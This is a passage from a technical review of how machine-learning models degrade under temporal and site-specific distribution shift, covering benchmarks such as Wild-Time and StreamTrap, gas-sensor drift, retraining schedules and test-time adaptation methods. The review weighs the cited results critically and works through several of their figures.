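Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a similar benchmark, *Wild-Time*, for changes over time. They trained models on the early years of five dated datasets and tested them on the later years. For example, the training data for the high-school portraits, which Kumar and colleagues also used, end in 1970. They compared ordinary training with twelve alternatives. Methods such as CORAL need groups to compare, so the researchers used overlapping windows of years as groups in place of cameras.

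| Task | Held-out data from the training years | Later years | Best later score of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 (weight averaging) |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 (ordinary training) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
| News category from headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) |
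| Field of a paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 (EWC) |

The first two columns of scores are for ordinary training. All scores are accuracies in per cent, except those for predicting deaths, which are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score, though the paper's abstract gives 20%. As in WILDS, a large drop was a condition for including a dataset.

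No alternative consistently beat ordinary training. Weight averaging, which averages a model's parameters from several points in its training, did best on portraits, and mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, did best on headlines. The gains on portraits and deaths were about five points each, smaller than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training, which was 6.2 points on portraits and 9.0 on deaths.

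The gain on paper titles is much larger than that noise. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a model on one period after another and penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier periods. Training in date order without the penalty scored 50.3, against 50.4 for EWC, so the improvement came from weighting the model towards recent years, as the window formula would suggest for steady drift. On satellite images, training in date order lowered the score by ten points.

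### Which models decay fastest

A single split date can fall just before a period when the model does well or badly, so *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tries every split date in three datasets. The first is the full set of 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, divided into years. The second is 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years and used to predict star ratings. The third is scientific titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, divided into years and used to assign subject areas.

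For each period i, Holzinger and Colletti trained a model on all data up to and including i, then scored it on every period j. They put the scores in a matrix M, where M(i, j) is the score on period j of the model trained up to period i. Entries with j = i come from held-out data in the last training period, and entries with j > i come from later periods. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the j = i entries minus the average of the j > i entries, with the sign reversed for reviews, where they measure error.

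On the portraits they trained twelve networks from scratch, with 75,000 to 2.2 million parameters. They also took nine image encoders that other developers had pretrained on large collections, with 22 to 93 million parameters, froze them, and trained only a final layer. These are four of the 21 models:

| Model | Last training year | Future years | Decay in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
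|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Small network with no built-in image structure | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, the most accurate frozen encoder | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S, the frozen encoder with least decay | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Convolutional networks analyze images by combining small local patterns. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make these networks accurate within the training years are also the first to stop being informative. To support this, they mapped the pixels that most influenced each model's answer. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the most influential areas for the convolutional network narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, while a network without built-in image structure used the whole frame, including the background. They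 suggest that the narrow features are tied to the hairstyles, clothing and image quality of their time.

The decay figures only partly support this. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so a model that starts at 69% can fall much less than one that starts at 93%. The last column, calculated from their figures, corrects for that. The large convolutional network then no longer stands out, since eight of the nine frozen encoders lost a larger share than it did. The averages also include models trained on the first few years alone, which were close to guessing from the start. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks 16.7. The smallest networks of most types also decayed less than larger ones.

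When choosing a model to deploy, accuracy on future data matters more than decay, and the large convolutional network was more accurate on future years than any frozen encoder. The encoders received 32-by-32-pixel portraits and had only a final layer adjusted to the task, so the result is weak evidence about large pretrained models that developers have fully retrained on it.

The reviews show the same pattern. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the largest decay, up to 0.128 in squared error averaged over the five star ratings. A frozen language model, DeBERTa-v3, had the smallest, at 0.043. But the fastest-decaying recurrent network had the lower error on future reviews, 0.824 against 0.849 for DeBERTa-v3. The order reversed only when the training data were old. After training on the first half of 2014 alone, the same recurrent network had an error of 1.127 on later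 reviews, and DeBERTa-v3 had 1.083.

On the abstracts, nearly all models started at an area under the curve of about 97 to 98% and lost about three points. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, lost 6.5 points on the abstracts, so a model that is steady on one kind of data may not be steady on another. Both text tests probably underestimate drift, because the models trained for these tasks take their features from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. Even a model "trained up to 2014" therefore benefits from text written later.

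### Sensors that drift on their own

Portraits and reviews change because people change, whereas chemical sensors, like the pressure sensor, drift by themselves as their surfaces age and become contaminated. The best-known record of this drift is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), by Alexander Vergara. It contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken by the same 16 metal-oxide sensors over 36 months and divided into ten chronological batches. Each measurement consists of 128 numbers, eight per sensor. According to *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), the experimenters deliberately left a five-month gap so that the sensors would become contaminated.

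Within each of the first nine batches, a classifier trained on part of the batch identified the gas in the rest with 98.9 to 100% accuracy. The sensor readings therefore continued to distinguish the gases almost perfectly, although the patterns that distinguished them changed. If a classifier trained on the first months' data fails on a late batch, the cause is this change, because a model trained on late measurements classifies them just as well.

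In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara's group responded by combining the outputs of a set of classifiers. Others have looked for fixed models that last longer. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) trained on the first two batches and tested on the other eight. Its neural networks beat a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and its best variants helped most in batches seven to nine. But *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) argued that existing corrections generalised weakly to completely new drifted data, and recommended using a few fresh labels. In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) tabulate 22 earlier corrections, most of which need labelled data or stored batches. Their method updates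 after each unlabelled reading, so that it could run on a small device.

All of this work relies on data from one sensor array exposed to pure gases in one laboratory. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) adds a 12-month record from a commercial device with 62 sensors, because few such datasets exist and some are outdated or poorly documented.

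Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. If an experimenter measures one gas after another, a model can use the sensors' slow drift to infer when a measurement was made, and therefore which gas it was. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* found that, in another popular gas dataset, short-term drift was enough to identify the gas or the trial, even after correction for each sensor's starting level. It lists 18 publications that used the data without precautions and may have overestimated their accuracy.

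### Harder data or an outdated model

Unusually, each period in the gas record is easy to classify on its own. Elsewhere, accuracy can fall because later data are harder for any model, even a newly trained one, so retraining would recover less than the drop suggests. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that researchers have largely underestimated this effect. In their plots of the portraits, the two genders form separate clusters in the decade from 1955 and overlap increasingly afterwards.

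To separate the two causes, they compare the old model with models trained on the later periods themselves. Let A(t, u) be the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period u. Their Temporal Adaptation Score for the n periods after t is

[A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)].

The score is the sum of the old model's accuracies across periods, divided by the sum of the accuracies of a fresh model for each period. A score of 100% means the old model does as well as the fresh ones, even if both have low accuracy. When the old model does better than a fresh one, Iovine and colleagues count the two as equal.

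A model from around 1970 was 99% accurate on portraits from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones, but its score, which compares it with fresh models, was about 90%. Fresh models must therefore have averaged about 86% on the later years, so about 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age. Two other results also suggest that portraits from the 1970s onward were unusually hard. Holzinger and Colletti's models trained up to 1978 mostly did better on later years than on 1978, with the large convolutional network scoring 91.4% on later years and 85.9% on 1978. Yao and colleagues' models, trained on data from before 1970, did better on 1991 to 1996 than on 1981 to 1986. A benchmark that splits this record at 1970 therefore exaggerates the accuracy lost by not updating.

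On satellite images, by contrast, a model with ordinary training averaged 31.9% accuracy in its training year and 25.7% in later years, or 81% of the starting level. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was lower, at 74.6%. Later images were no harder on average, so accuracy fell because the model was out of date.

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues had already warned that some test data may be harder in itself, as with wheat, whose ears are harder to count in regions where farmers plant it more densely. Where they could, they added some data from the test conditions to the training set and kept the test images the same. For land use, this raised accuracy in the worst-served region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so those 16 points are due to shift. They did not do this for the camera traps, and relied on having assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random. But the model scored 37.4 on a second group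 of unseen cameras, which they used for tuning, and 31.0 on the test cameras. Because two random groups of new cameras differed by six points, the 16-point gap between seen and unseen cameras is an uncertain estimate of the effect of shift.

The adaptation score needs labels from the later periods, so it can only describe a model's past performance. It also compares the old model with fresh models that each learn from a single period, and if those are poor, a poor old model can look well adapted. On the satellite images the fresh models averaged about 32%, while Yao and colleagues' model, trained on everything up to 2015, scored 54% on images from 2016 and 2017.

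Iovine and colleagues propose two further measures. The Stability Horizon is how long the old model keeps a chosen share of a fresh model's accuracy. It averaged 4.5 years for ordinary training on satellite images, but they set the share at 60%. A model with 19% accuracy would therefore count as stable if a fresh one reached 32%. The Drift Horizon is the time until the accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold. It includes rises in accuracy as well as falls and involves no comparison with a fresh model, so it can't distinguish harder data from an outdated model.

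### What training can prevent in advance

Built-in robustness begins with broader training data. If every hyena in the training set stands in the same grassland, a model can identify hyenas by the grassland as well as by the animal. Photographs of hyenas from many places make the background useless as a clue, so the model has to rely on the animal. Classifiers for camera-trap images need a lot of this variety because each camera has its own scenery and usual species. Koh and colleagues think their classifier learned to associate particular species with particular places, even though it was trained on images from 243 cameras.

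Augmentation adds variety by blurring, darkening or blending the training images. It works when the developer correctly guesses how later images will differ. Koh and colleagues cite one study in which adding blur in training improved results on real blurry photographs, and another in which a method that made models more robust on a standard image collection consistently harmed them on satellite images. In Wild-Time, a blending method called LISA raised scores by four points on the portraits but lowered them by nearly two on land use. Mixup lowered scores on the portraits by almost three points.

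Large pretrained models have learned features from far more varied data than any one project could collect. GPT-5 was nearly equally accurate in the Serengeti and Nkhotakota, which suggests that very large models can work well across sites, but it runs on a server. The smallest frozen encoder in Holzinger and Colletti's comparison has 22 million parameters, which take up 22 megabytes at one byte each. The microcontrollers in Pavan and colleagues' survey have around one megabyte of memory. Even among small networks, larger ones are more accurate on later data. On future portraits, a convolutional network with 94,000 parameters scored 74.7%, while one with 2.1 million scored 79.0%.

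Developers can test built-in robustness before release, which is its great practical advantage. They hold back all the data from some cameras, or from the latest years, and score the model on it using correct labels. The same test also helps them choose better training settings. When Koh and colleagues chose settings by the score on unseen cameras rather than seen ones, macro F1 at the test cameras rose from 29.8 to 31.0. In a tumour-detection task, the same change raised accuracy at a new hospital from 65.8% to 70.3%. A fixed model also needs no training in the field.

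A model built for every condition it might meet must spread its capacity over all of them, so a small model often does better with a narrower range. Rastikerdar and colleagues trained a compact classifier on only the ten most frequent species in each region, using training images made by pasting animals onto empty frames from each camera site. On those ten species in Nkhotakota, it scored 81.4%, against 71.8% for SpeciesNet. In New Hampshire, where SpeciesNet's training data may overlap with the test sites, SpeciesNet scored 91.9% and the compact classifier 80.3%.

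A fixed classifier can't name a species that isn't on its list, however much training it gets. The compact classifier scored 0% on the species missing from its list, which made up about 7% of the images in the Serengeti, 9% in Nkhotakota and 3% in New Hampshire. SpeciesNet largely avoids this problem because it has 2,000 labels. It has a label for every animal in Nkhotakota, but it was right on only 44% of the images of the less common species that the compact classifier leaves out.

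## Retraining on a site's own labelled data, replayed in time order

Fixed models do badly at new sites and on species their training data covered poorly. A camera's own photographs show its site and the species there, so training on them should help. Jeon and colleagues tested this with StreamTrap, a benchmark that applies their streaming evaluation, in 30-day intervals, to 546 cameras from 17 datasets.

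### What the replay includes

The photographs come from LILA BC, a public archive of labelled wildlife images. Jeon and colleagues ran MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in photographs, and cropped each image to the animal and a margin of its surroundings. They left out images with no animal, with more than one species, or with a detector confidence of 80% or less. They then kept only cameras with more than 1,000 remaining images over at least six months. This filtering removed 80% of the images and 89% of the cameras. The remaining cameras are mostly busy ones with detectable animals, which are good conditions for retraining. Two collections, from the Serengeti and New Zealand, supply 327 of the 546 cameras.

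Frames from one burst are nearly identical, so Jeon and colleagues put each burst entirely in either the training set or the test set. The average camera contributes about 5,900 images, including test images. The models learn from correct labels for all past images, without a device's limits, so the results are closer to an upper bound on how well on-device updating would perform than to a forecast.

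### Leaving the model alone, and retraining it

Every camera starts with BioCLIP 2, which can name more than 800,000 species without training at the site. It compares an image with the common names of the candidate species and picks the closest match. Its accuracy, with every species counting equally, averaged 84.3% across the cameras. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras, where an update can improve it little, and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

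Naive retraining continues training BioCLIP 2 on the site's images with the standard loss and updates every parameter. Jeon and colleagues compared it with an improved recipe on 20 cameras that span the range of starting accuracy. They completed the same experiments on 116 cameras, including those 20.

| Model | Average over 20 cameras | Average over 116 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, unadapted | 75.8% | 79.2% |
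| Naive retraining | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Retraining with the recipe | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Hindsight upper bound | 90.4% | 89.3% |

Naive retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%. The recipe raised average accuracy by 6.4 points on the 20 cameras but only 3.6 on the 116. Jeon and colleagues' web page for the project lists different averages for 20 cameras, with a gain of 2.9 points. A gain of three or four points is therefore a better estimate than 6.4.

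Nearly all of the gain came from cameras where BioCLIP 2 performed poorly before adaptation. At the eight cameras where it scored about 70% or less, the recipe raised the average from 63.6% to 79.7%. At the other twelve, the average went from 84.0% to 83.9%, and five of them scored 1.0 to 6.7 points below the unadapted model. The full set of 546 cameras starts from a higher average than either sample, so the average gain across all of them is probably smaller than 3.6 points.

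The upper bound comes from a model trained with the same recipe on images from all of a site's intervals, including later ones. No deployed device could have that model, but the bound shows how much training on a site's own images could help. On the 116 cameras, retraining in time order closed about a third of the gap between the unadapted model and this bound.

### What a species list contributes

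In these tests, the model is given in advance a short list of the species to expect at each camera. On ten randomly chosen cameras, Jeon and colleagues replaced that list with all 1,096 labels in the benchmark.

| Model | Short list | All 1,096 labels | Short list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, unadapted | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Retraining with the recipe | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
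| Hindsight upper bound | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Retraining added 39 points when the model had no list of the site's species, largely because it taught the model which animals live there, but only 1.2 points when the model had the list. A local ecologist can often write such a list before the camera is installed, and here giving the list to the unadapted model improved it more than retraining on months of labelled images without the list.

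The main tests leave out species with fewer than ten images in an interval. When these species were included (last column), the recipe's gain nearly vanished, and the model trained on the most data did worst. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to the common animals. Many ecologists install cameras to find rare animals, so an update that improves average performance may not help them.

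### Why a site's own images can make a model worse

Some of the harm from retraining is unrelated to time order. When Jeon and colleagues trained naively on each camera's whole record, the model still did worse than the unadapted one at 214 of the 546 cameras. They attribute this mainly to class imbalance. Two species dominate most cameras' records, so training error falls fastest when the model gets those two right. With a few dozen images of a rare species, the model tends to memorise the images instead of learning what the animal looks like.

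Change between intervals accounts for the rest. Naive training on whole records averaged 85.9% on 20 cameras, while naive training in time order averaged 53.2% on 20 others chosen by a different criterion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of cameras is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Jeon and colleagues' score for changing class frequencies is the average, over a camera's record, of

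Dⱼ = Σ |p(c, j) − p(c, j+1)|, summed over all species c,

where p(c, j) is the share of species c among the images from interval j. Suppose a camera photographs only impala and zebra, and impala make up 80%, then 50%, then 90% of the images. The first change is 0.3 for impala plus 0.3 for zebra, or 0.6. The second is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The score is 0.7, close to that of their high-drift example camera.

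The score doesn't account for backgrounds or for whether a mix of animals is new or returning. A camera whose animals alternate between the same two mixes every month gets a high score, even though a model trained on the whole record has already had examples of both.

Accuracy here counts species equally, so a change in their proportions lowers it only through the training data. Suppose ten species visit a site and the camera has photographed four of them so far. Every training image raises the score of one of those four and lowers the scores of the other nine, including the six that have not appeared. After enough training, the model never predicts those six. If the next interval contains the original four and two newcomers, even a model that classifies the original four perfectly reaches only 67% accuracy.

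### A loss that corrects for counts, and a smaller update

The recipe changes the loss and limits how much of the model can move. A classifier gives each species c a score s(c). The standard loss, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct species y:

loss = −log [ exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(c)) ].

The replacement, balanced softmax, multiplies each term by n(c), the number of training images of species c:

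loss = −log [ n(y)·exp(s(y)) / Σ n(c)·exp(s(c)) ].

Suppose a camera has 900 images of wildebeest and 100 of hyena, and 1% of each are dark blurs that look the same. The training set then holds nine wildebeest blurs and one hyena blur. The standard loss is lowest when the model gives a blur a 90% probability of being a wildebeest, so the wildebeest score must exceed the hyena score by log 9, about 2.2. Under balanced softmax, the counts already supply the nine-to-one ratio, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In use, the counts are dropped, and the model treats a blur as equally likely to be either animal. A species with no images has a count of zero and drops out of the softmax sum, so training no longer pushes its score down directly.

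This correction suits a test that weights every species equally. If nine in ten blurry images at the site show wildebeest, "wildebeest" is the better label for a blurry image, and a model without the correction gets more images right overall. The correction is therefore a better choice for detecting hyenas than for counting all the animals.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the update. It keeps a large weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, making B 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000 reduces the number of trained values from a million to 16,000. Jeon and colleagues use this rank of 8 in the layers that combine information from different parts of the image. The model can still adapt to the site, but it has less room to memorise individual images or overwrite what it learned earlier.

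Neither balanced softmax nor LoRA did much alone. In tests on 20 cameras, with whole records as training data, naive training scored 85.9%, balanced softmax 85.1%, LoRA 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. One plausible reason is that a model free to change every parameter can memorise its training images under either loss, after which the correction has little effect. Two other losses for unbalanced data scored 83.2% each, and two other ways of limiting the update scored 76.6% and 85.3%, though Jeon and colleagues didn't try these in combination. Because this comparison used whole records, it does not show which of the two changes contributes more when data arrive in time order.

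With whole records, the recipe beat the unadapted model at 474 of the 546 cameras, compared with 332 for naive training. It still did worse than the unadapted model by more than five points at 22 cameras. Jeon and colleagues examined these and blame poor images, in which the animal is hard to see, at 16 of them. At the other six, the training and test images were taken in very different conditions, such as mostly by day in one set and mostly at night in the other.

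### Settings picked with hindsight

Three further adjustments leave the training alone and change the model, or the choice of model, afterwards.

Logit calibration adds a constant γ to the scores of species that were absent or scarce in the latest interval. If a retrained model gives a warthog image a score of 5 for impala and 2 for warthog, any γ above 3 corrects the prediction. But if γ is too large, the model misclassifies impala as warthogs.

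Weight blending takes a weighted average of the original parameters θ and the retrained parameters θ′, αθ + (1 − α)θ′. At α = 1 the site's images have no influence, and at α = 0 the retrained model is unchanged. Values in between keep some of BioCLIP 2's general knowledge.

The third adjustment is to choose among all the models saved so far instead of always using the newest, which may help where seasonal conditions recur.

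| Method, on 50 further cameras | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recipe in time order | 79.8% |
| Recipe + logit calibration | 83.7% |
| Recipe + weight blending | 83.2% |
| Recipe + best saved model | 86.1% |
| Recipe + best of the three at each camera | 86.7% |
| Hindsight upper bound | 87.0% |

All the gains from the first row to the last depend on hindsight. Jeon and colleagues picked the values of γ and α that gave the highest accuracy, and chose the saved model by its score on the same test images used for the reported results. They describe these results as an optimistic bound. They also drew the 50 cameras only from those where the hindsight model beats the unadapted one.

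Picking the model that scores best on the test images raises the measured accuracy even when all the models are equally good. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 100 images. Each score would vary by about four points by chance, and the best of ten independent scores would be about six points too high on average. Saved models from one camera make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but chance probably explains some of the 6.3-point gain from choosing a saved model.

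Hospital data only weakly support using older models. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on 2018. The 2013 model did best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.881, but the 2017 model scored 0.878. Another option is to keep a single model and weight its training data. StreamTrap's models weight all past images equally, while *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers a weighting between that and using only the latest data.

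### Whether a model can stop updating

Jeon and colleagues also froze the recipe's model partway through the records of eight cameras that had run for more than a year, and tested it on all the later intervals. Accuracy was 76.2% with no updating, 73.1% when updating stopped after the first quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half, 82.7% after three quarters and 84.9% after all of them. They interpret the rise as evidence that the gains from updating accumulate.

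However, the test periods are not comparable. The unadapted model was tested on the whole record, while the model frozen at three quarters was tested only on the last quarter. A model that learned nothing could produce the same first four numbers if its accuracy in successive quarters were 85.5%, 63.7%, 72.9% and 82.7%. Its average would then be 76.2% over all four quarters, 73.1% over the last three, 77.8% over the last two and 82.7% over the last alone. Swings of this size do occur, as at one of Rastikerdar and Guan's sites, where accuracy fell by 24 points between the first and last thirds of the record.

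The 84.9% cannot come from later intervals, because none remain. It probably comes from a model that was scored while it kept updating. If so, the fairest comparison is with the unadapted model's 76.2%. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?*, which covers the same number of cameras and datasets, concludes that a site may need updates less often as time goes on. That may well be right, but the freezing figures are not enough to confirm it.

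A better design tests every model on the same period. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, one model retrains every quarter and another every half-year, both on all past patients. Their training data is the same when they are tested on the first and third quarters of a year. The quarterly model has newer data only in the second and fourth quarters, so a performance gap that appears only in those quarters measures the value of the extra update.

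*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replays five years of visits to a children's emergency department and compares, year by year, a fixed model with one retrained weekly. Both predicted which patients the hospital would admit. In 2019 their areas under the curve were nearly equal, at 0.852 for the fixed model and 0.851 for the retrained one. By 2024 these had fallen to 0.799 and 0.838. The fixed model's predicted risks became less accurate faster than its ranking of patients did. Its calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual admission rates, rose from 2.73 to 10.6, while the retrained model's fell from 2.47 to 1.78. Retraining monthly was not significantly worse than retraining weekly.

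Shops may also be able to retrain less often. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that doing so did not harm sales forecasts, and that moving from weekly to monthly updates could cut computation by almost 75%. But hospitals and shops, unlike camera operators, learn the right answer for every past case without anyone labelling it.

The nearest wearable example is a small study, *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which recalibrated each wearer's model on data from previous days, for five people over five days. Accuracy fell without recalibration and improved with it. Recalibrating simpler models could not easily match the drift resistance of models that used the order of the signal over time, so built-in robustness mattered even when fresh labelled data were available every day.

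### Predicting whether the next update will help

If some updates help and others hurt, an operator would like to know which kind an update will be before making it. Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between updating and skipping at 80 cameras, and selected the cases so that updating was right in half of them.

| Policy | Cases where skipping is right | Cases where updating is right |
|---|---|---|
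| Always skip | 86.2% | 64.6% |
| Always update | 65.3% | 89.6% |

A wrong decision in either direction loses more than 20 points. Two simple signals were tested for making the decision: the model's average confidence on the new images, and the distance between those images and each species' stored average features. Each was right only 47 to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Always deciding correctly would have gained 11.34 points over the simple methods.

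Both signals measure how unusual the current images are, as does the drift trigger in Rastikerdar and Guan's camera system. Whether an update will help also depends on whether the next interval resembles the current one. If a herd passes through for three weeks, the images look unusual, but a model updated on them may perform worse the following month.

Based on the figures in the table, choosing perfectly whether to update beats always updating by 20.9 points multiplied by the share of intervals in which updating hurts. The gain is about 10 points if updating hurts in half the intervals, and about 4 if it hurts in one in five. The benchmark fixes the share at one half, so its gain is larger than a perfect rule would achieve at a site where most updates help.

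Decisions also depend on what an update costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They prove that if training on one more period's data changes the error rate in any later period by at most L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and L = 0.05, that allows at most three. If L is 0.01 instead, the limit is below zero, so the operator should never retrain.

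One method for deciding when to retrain fits a simple regression to the error rates of past models on past periods. Its inputs include the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them and measures of the shift. The regression forecasts the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained, with uncertainty ranges. The method retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without it.

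The forecasting rule had the lowest cost on six of seven time-ordered datasets, two of which were synthetic. Another cost-based method did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The comparison also included drift detectors, which don't take cost into account and so retrained equally often whether the cost of retraining was low or high. By contrast, on electricity prices the forecasting rule retrained 0.1 times on average when α was 0.9 and 2.5 times when α was 0.1, while the best possible schedules retrained 0 and 5.6 times.

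On iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap images, the rule's cost was 3.05, against 3.74 for the best drift detector and 2.50 for the best possible schedule, so it closed just over half the gap between them. That result comes from three trials that pooled images from many locations. Regol and colleagues also allowed a different pretrained network in each period, so some of the variation the rule predicted may come from the networks rather than drift. The rule needs measured error rates from earlier periods, and the main experiments used about seven before it started. For a camera with 30-day periods, that means roughly seven months of labelled images before the first forecast.

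## Laboratory benchmarks of adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled inputs that a device collects anyway, without the correct answers that retraining relied on. The impossibility results show that no such method can work on every shift, so researchers ask which shifts a method can handle and with what drawbacks. They mostly test this in the laboratory by damaging ordinary photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to test images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same to small images in ten classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and most studies use the highest.

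### How the methods work

Each layer of an image network produces many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different patterns. Many networks apply batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation so that the next layer receives numbers in a consistent range. The network then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In ordinary use, the average and standard deviation come from the training data.

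Fog changes the average and standard deviation of a channel's values. Suppose they were 0 and 1 in training and are 2 and 0.5 in fog. A value of 2.5 is then one standard deviation above the average, but normalizing it with the training statistics leaves it at 2.5, as if it were extreme. Normalizing with the foggy statistics gives 1. The simplest form of adaptation therefore recomputes the statistics from the current batch, the group of images that the device processes together. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that this alone raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, from 17.3% to 27.9% on a long stream of changing corruptions.

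A small or unbalanced batch makes these statistics unreliable. If all the images come from one burst, the average reflects the wildebeest in them as much as the fog. NOTE, a method for streams in which consecutive images are similar, corrects the statistics only where an image differs clearly from the training data, and learns from a buffer of images balanced across predicted classes.

A second family of methods makes the model more certain. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction. For class probabilities p(c), it is

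H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

which is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tent treats the entropy of the model's predictions as a loss and lowers it by gradient descent, changing only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a hyena, and the model gives wildebeest a probability of 0.5, hyena 0.3 and zebra 0.2. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.03. Gradient descent on the entropy raises the score for wildebeest and lowers the other two. After a few steps the probabilities might be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy would then be 0.61, but the model would be more certain of the wrong animal. SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), reduces this risk by skipping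 very uncertain images. It also looks for parameters whose loss stays low under small changes, so that one bad update does less harm.

SHOT assigns pseudo-labels by clustering. For each class, it averages the features of all the stored images, weighting each image by the model's probability for that class. It then gives each image the label of the nearest average and trains the feature extractor on these labels while keeping the final classifier frozen. If fog has pushed 40% of the hyenas across the old boundary between hyena and wildebeest, the hyena average may still be the nearest one to every hyena, in which case they all get the correct label. SHOT's loss also rewards varied predictions across a batch, to discourage the model from giving every image the same answer.

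T3A adjusts only the classifier and needs no gradients. It replaces the classifier's stored pattern for each class with an average of the features of test images that the model classified confidently, much like the prototype classifier described earlier.

T3A and recomputed statistics are both forward-only methods, which use ordinary prediction passes and no backpropagation. Some newer forward-only methods estimate which way to move the parameters by comparing the results of two passes, according to the overview in *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025).

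### Adapting once and then freezing the model

Researchers usually score a method on the same batches it is adapting to. In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) argue that phones and cameras can't work this way, because they have little data and few opportunities to run an update. In their benchmark, a model adapts to a small set of images, and the device saves the adapted model and uses it, frozen, to classify everything that follows. They also froze the normalisation statistics, so their accuracies are lower than those in most other papers. They report the median of five runs.

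On CIFAR-10-C images with heavy noise, the small network ResNet-26 was 26.9% accurate without adaptation. Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer, and Tent reached only 46% with 8,192. T3A did not improve accuracy with any number of images tested. SHOT began to help at about 128 images, and reached 1.74 times the unadapted accuracy with 256 images and 2.74 times, or about 74%, with 8,192. In fog, where the unadapted model was 60.6% accurate, SHOT's best accuracy was 1.39 times as high.

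After adapting to 128 images, SHOT scored 45.3% on those images but 37.1% on all 10,000 images with the same corruption. Its gain was about 18 points on the images it had adapted to, which is the usual measure, and 10 points on the full set, which resembles the data the frozen model would later classify.

These numbers are large for a camera trap, since the average StreamTrap camera has only about 5,900 images in total. A month of images might be enough for SHOT to begin to help, but probably not for Tent.

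More data can also make a model worse. With a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when the adaptation set grew from 4,096 to 8,192 images, though this was still better than the unadapted model's accuracy of about 68%. Danilowski and colleagues could not explain the drop, but they saw the same model lose accuracy from batch to batch as it adapted. Without labels, a device could not have detected that it should have stopped earlier.

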